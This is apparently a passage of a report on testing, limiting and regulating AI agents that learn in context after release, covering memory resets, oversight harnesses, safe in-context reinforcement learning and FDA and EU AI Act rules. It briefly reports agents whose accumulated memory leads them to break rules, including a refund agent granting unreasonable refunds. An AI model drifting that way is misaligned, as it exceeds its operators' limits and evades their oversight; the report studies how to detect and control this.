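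*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* found that when models could only recognise a task, neither more examples nor a larger model improved performance. When models had to learn new pairings of inputs and labels, performance kept rising with more examples and was better in larger models. A learning curve that levels off after a few examples therefore suggests recognition, although learning a simple new rule would produce the same shape.

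*A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) concludes that language models probably both recognise skills they already have and learn new ones, to varying degrees. The ability to recognise skills develops early in pretraining, while the ability to learn new ones develops much more slowly and appears only in large enough models. This evidence comes from models that were given examples, and it may not apply to agents that have to find their own.

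A more direct test is to write a prompt that uses no facts from the session and check whether it produces the same improvement. The expert instructions in Continual-ARC improved note-keeping in this way, so the agent probably already had that ability. But the agent still had to discover each puzzle's rule from the demonstrations, because no instructions written in advance could have contained it. Failing to find such a prompt is weaker evidence, because a better prompt may exist, and the agent could still arrive at it in its own notes after release.

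## Testing, limiting and regulating systems that learn in use

A test at release covers only the histories that the testers tried. If an agent keeps learning after release, testers have to keep testing it as its experience grows. Designers can also limit what it learns, although most limits reduce its performance.

### Measuring a curve instead of a score

A basic test gives many copies of an agent a series of tasks and records their performance at several points. Each copy has a partner that gets the same tasks in the same order, but the software wipes the partner's memory before every task. The invented figures in this table describe an agent that handles customer requests, with 400 sessions of each kind.

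| Task in the session | Solved, with memory | Solved, memory wiped | Broke a rule, with memory | Broke a rule, memory wiped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 44% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 66% | 55% | 9% | 2% |

The agent with memory improved by 25 percentage points. But the wiped copies improved by 14 points without remembering anything, so the later tasks must have been easier, and memory accounts for only 11 points of the final score. Shuffling the tasks for each pair would remove the trend in difficulty. The margin of error on the 11 points is about 7 points. With only 100 sessions of each kind, it would be about 13, and the whole benefit of memory could be chance. The margin depends on the number of sessions rather than the number of tasks, because tasks within a session share a history and aren't independent.

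A score alone isn't enough, because the last two columns show that memory made the agent better at its job and also more likely to break the rules. A test that stopped at task 5 would have missed this. Shao and colleagues' refund agent behaved safely until round 60, so a test should last at least as long as the longest session the agent will have in use.

An agent may also complete twenty ordinary tasks without learning the bad lesson that a later customer teaches it. Testers can therefore start some copies of the agent with prepared histories that contain unfair ratings, outdated rules or reversed feedback. They also need to test the agent in the harness it will run in, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games ranged from 13% to 95% depending on the harness. Because an agent can remember its tests, testers should copy its memory, run the tests with the copy and then discard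 the copy.

The choice of new tasks for testing matters too. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a task can be new without being very different from the training tasks. If an agent trains with goals on the black squares of a chessboard, a goal on a white square is new, but the agent can reach it by blending what it learned about the neighbouring squares. In their own experiments, goals and obstacles appear mostly near the centre of the map during training and mostly near the edges during testing.

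### Resets, caps and controls on memory

The simplest limit is to wipe the context after every task, which returns the agent to the state that the testers examined. This can greatly reduce performance. Claude Code, for example, lost more than half its score on the database questions in Continual Learning Bench when it started fresh each time.

Resets can also make an agent less safe, because an agent that has just started doesn't know where the dangers are. Kwon and colleagues at the University of Virginia trained distilled agents to work within a cost budget. In all five environments, their cost-adjusted agent went over budget less often after the first episode. Wiping its memory after each episode would keep it at the stage where it goes over budget most often.

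A reset may also miss some of what has changed. *Layered Mutability* (2026) discusses agents that can edit several kinds of stored material, such as a file describing their character and separate layers of memory. In a preliminary experiment, an agent still behaved differently from the original after a shallow revert, which restored only part of what had changed. Someone who checked only that part would have thought the agent was back to normal.

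Capping the length of a session is less drastic. In the invented example, a cap of five tasks would avoid the rule-breaking at task 20, though the problem could have started at any point between tasks 5 and 20. How much a cap reduces performance depends on how the agent was trained. Moeini and colleagues found that agents trained directly on reward did better with a longer context, while agents trained by algorithm distillation did better with a shorter one.

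Another approach is to control what enters the memory. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes software that keeps an agent's update to its own instructions only if measurements support it and it doesn't break a set of protected cases. The software also checks the whole collection of updates, since updates that each help can do harm together. This kind of control doesn't have to lower performance. Cheng and colleagues' coding agents did better when they could use each saved skill only on the family of tasks it came from.

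Keeping dated versions of the memory interferes even less with the agent, since it doesn't change what the agent reads. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) recommend regular snapshots of an agent's memory, its tools and the rules it operates under. A company that notices odd behaviour needs these snapshots to tell whether the agent has changed or is only showing its normal variation. It can run the old and new versions on the same requests, and go back to the old one if necessary.

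Designers can also separate exploring from acting. The agent practises somewhere safe, people review its notes, and the notes are read-only when it starts real work. On AppWorld, the agent with ACE's itemised notes scored almost the same with notes from practice alone as when it also kept learning during the test. Freezing the notes would hurt performance more if the real work involved something that practice hadn't covered, such as the odd column names in one company's database.

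### Exploring within a budget

Some agents have to explore during real use. Research on safe in-context reinforcement learning gives such an agent a second signal, a cost, along with a budget it should not exceed. Moeini and colleagues define the problem as maximising

E[G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K], subject to E[C_k] ≤ δ for every episode k,

where G_k is the return of episode k, C_k is its total cost, δ is the budget and E stands for an average over the randomness in the agent and its environment. The weights stay frozen throughout, so the agent can find out what is costly only from its context.

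Their method, SCARED, trains the network on many tasks to maximise the return minus a penalty,

λ × Σₖ max(0, E[C_k] − δ).

Episodes within the budget add nothing to the penalty. After each round of training, λ rises in proportion to how far the worst episode exceeded the budget, so the penalty for exceeding it grows until the agent stops doing so.

Moeini and colleagues prove that if further rounds of this procedure change neither the policy nor λ, the policy is the best one that respects the budget. The proof assumes that each round finds the best possible policy for the current λ, and that some policy can meet the budget in every episode. They don't prove that training will reach this point, and training can enforce the budget only on the training tasks.

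The constraint also applies to the average cost across episodes, so a single episode can exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 10, and each episode has a 90% chance of a cost of 0 and a 10% chance of a cost of 100. The expected cost is 10, which satisfies the constraint.

In the experiments, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in all five environments, including a version of Dark Room with 25 hidden obstacles on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent explored more and achieved a higher return when the budget was larger, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. SafeMeta, a baseline that updates its weights during testing, achieved a higher return than the other baselines on the running tasks but did not reduce its violations.

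A trained policy may still give some probability to an action that is likely to break the budget. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a shield that checks each action before the agent takes it. A second part of the network predicts the total cost for the rest of the episode if the agent takes that action. If the prediction exceeds the remaining budget by x, the shield multiplies the action's probability by e⁻ˣ, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

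Suppose the agent has 3 units of budget left. It gives probability 0.2 to a slow route with a predicted cost of 2, and 0.8 to a fast route with a predicted cost of 5. The fast route would exceed the budget by 2, so its weight falls to 0.8 × e⁻², or about 0.11. After rescaling, the agent takes the slow route 65% of the time and the fast one 35%. The shield makes exceeding the budget less likely but doesn't forbid it. A stricter version that removes actions predicted to exceed the budget gave similar results in most environments, but is more sensitive to prediction errors.

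The formal guarantee is correspondingly modest. Call the remaining budget minus the predicted future cost the margin. After one step, the new margin is at least

(old margin) − (error in the cost prediction) − (error from predicting the next state).

If the predictions are accurate, an agent with a comfortable margin will still have an action at the next step that stays within its limit. But prediction errors can add up over an episode, and the paper states that the result does not certify that the whole system is safe.

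The table compares SCARED's average results over the session with and without the shield. Ant and HalfCheetah are simulated running robots with a hidden speed limit.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, shield | Cost, no shield | Cost, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room with obstacles | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

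On HalfCheetah, the shield lowered the agent's cost by 81% but also lowered its return by 39%, probably because the shield's predictions were least accurate there and made the agent too cautious. On two navigation tasks, the shielded agent had higher costs than the unshielded one at first, and lower costs only from the second or third episode. The study's formal objective allows this because it limits the average cost over the session, not the cost of each episode. With a budget of 10, a session with a cost of 40 in the first episode and zero in the next three would meet the limit.

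The later work on distilled agents shows how much the choice of measure matters. In this table, "adjusted agent" means an agent whose software makes actions that count against its budget less likely after an episode that exceeds it.

| Task | Agent | Episodes over budget | Average overspend in those episodes | Average overspend over all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Unadjusted | 35.6% | 6 | 2.2 |
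| Ant | Adjusted | 18.4% | 12 | 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Unadjusted | 12.3% | 20 | 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Adjusted | 15.8% | 13 | 2.0 |

On Ant, the adjusted agent went over budget about half as often as the unadjusted one, but by twice as much each time. Most of the drop in frequency did not come from the adjustment itself. The researchers trained the two agents separately, and the adjusted one went over budget in only 21.0% of episodes even with its adjustment switched off. On HalfCheetah, the adjusted agent had a lower average cost but went over budget more often. Developers should report both frequency and total cost, because which matters more depends on the harm. Frequency matters most if any violation is a disaster, whereas the total may matter more for wear on a machine.

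All of this requires someone to define in advance what to limit. A budget like the one for collisions would have stopped the refund agent only if its designers had thought to count unreasonable refunds.

### Locked and adaptive medical software

Medical regulators were the first to face software that learns. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and its early approvals of AI were for "locked" algorithms. Ketryx's *A Complete Guide to the FDA's AI/ML Guidance for Medical Devices* explains that a locked algorithm stays the same after release, while an adaptive one evolves with new data. Patients lose the benefit of later improvements if the agency approves only locked algorithms, but an adaptive algorithm in use may differ from the version the agency reviewed.

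Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues criticised this division in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019). They argued that regulators should focus more on continuously monitoring risk and less on planning for future changes to an algorithm. Even a locked algorithm can become unreliable when its patients or surroundings change.

The FDA lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) noted that this could be especially useful for devices designed to evolve.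 The agency issued final guidance in December 2024 and again in August 2025 (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

A frozen model that learns in context doesn't fit well into either the locked or the adaptive category. Its algorithm is locked, because the same input, including the context, always gives the same probabilities, but its behaviour adapts as the context changes with use. A change control plan best suits updates that the manufacturer builds and tests before release. When a device learns from its own notes, a new lesson can affect the next patient before anyone has tested it. The plan could instead cover the memory system, for example by stating what the device may store,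 for how long, and which tests a note must pass first.

### The EU's rules and their dates

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means the Act covers systems whether or not they adapt. Nannini and colleagues read the phrase as including in-context learning and accumulated memory.

The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen applicants for jobs or credit. Before selling one, the provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. A later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment is a "substantial modification" if it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment.

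Article 43(4) makes an exception similar to the FDA's plans. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a recruitment agent that consults its own past decisions could use an unfair rejection as a precedent.

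These high-risk rules do not yet apply as of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The rules might never apply to a credit agent released in November 2027, even if it keeps learning from its cases for years, if its notes aren't part of its design.

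### Whether a change in context counts

One reading is that an agent with new notes has not changed. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises government guidance that describes agents as learning continuously. A typical agent's weights are fixed, and its memory is stored text that the software puts back into the prompt. According to the paper, this isn't "learning in any machine learning sense". A provider could therefore argue that the agent is the same product with a different input. It would then not "continue to learn", and neither the exception in Article 43(4) nor the duty on feedback loops would apply to it.

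The paper's claim about machine learning is too strong. Researchers have trained networks to learn in this way since 2016, and some of those networks outperform standard learning algorithms on new tasks. But a law can use the word "learn" more narrowly than researchers do, so these results don't settle the legal question.

The opposing reading starts from the Act's definition of a substantial modification, which refers to a change to the AI system and does not mention weights. An agent's memory and harness are parts of that system. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) applies this reading to agents that handle credit applications, where the model stays fixed and only the harness changes. It treats the exception for predetermined changes as the most important provision. Every change must pass through a gate that records it in a permanent log before it takes effect and keeps a record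 of rejected changes for examiners.

According to Nannini and colleagues, learning within a session is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw it, tested it and documented its risks. Updating the weights after release may be one if the assessment didn't cover it. The hardest case is memory that builds up across sessions and gradually changes what the agent does, because European product law treats a modification as a distinct event, such as a software update, and gradual change may involve no such event. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift can't be traced doesn't meet the Act's requirements. Since the July amendment, this applies from the new dates onwards.

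*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) raises a similar question with a case that involves no learning. A company uses the vendor's settings to adjust how a recruitment system scores candidates and to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Schnurr leaves open whether it would be a substantial modification. In another case, a hospital's warning system sets its alarms using risk scores from a second system. When the second system's provider improves those scores, the warning system may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

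The second reading fits the text better. Otherwise a provider could avoid reassessment by storing what a system learns in a file instead of in its weights, even if the effect on applicants was the same. But this reading leaves unclear how much drift is too much. Article 43(4) may not help much, because a provider can describe in advance the kinds of notes an agent may write, but not the lessons themselves. A plan that allowed notes about what customers value would have allowed the refund agent's rule.

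As of June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. They may not help with general-purpose assistants, which usually have no conformity assessment as a baseline. Schnurr adds that such an assistant might start doing high-risk work on its own initiative, without any company having decided to use it that way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act has a broader weakness, which is that it relies mostly on reports made before a product reaches the market. It calls for continuing oversight of how agents behave in practice, much as Babic and colleagues did for medical software.

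Many agents fall outside these rules. Nannini and colleagues classify a customer service agent that grants refunds as high-risk only if it contributes to decisions on matters such as credit or insurance. Otherwise, the rules on substantial modification would not cover it. In the United States, banking regulators' April 2026 guidance on models leaves out generative and agentic AI, although the regulators have said they will ask for information about its use.
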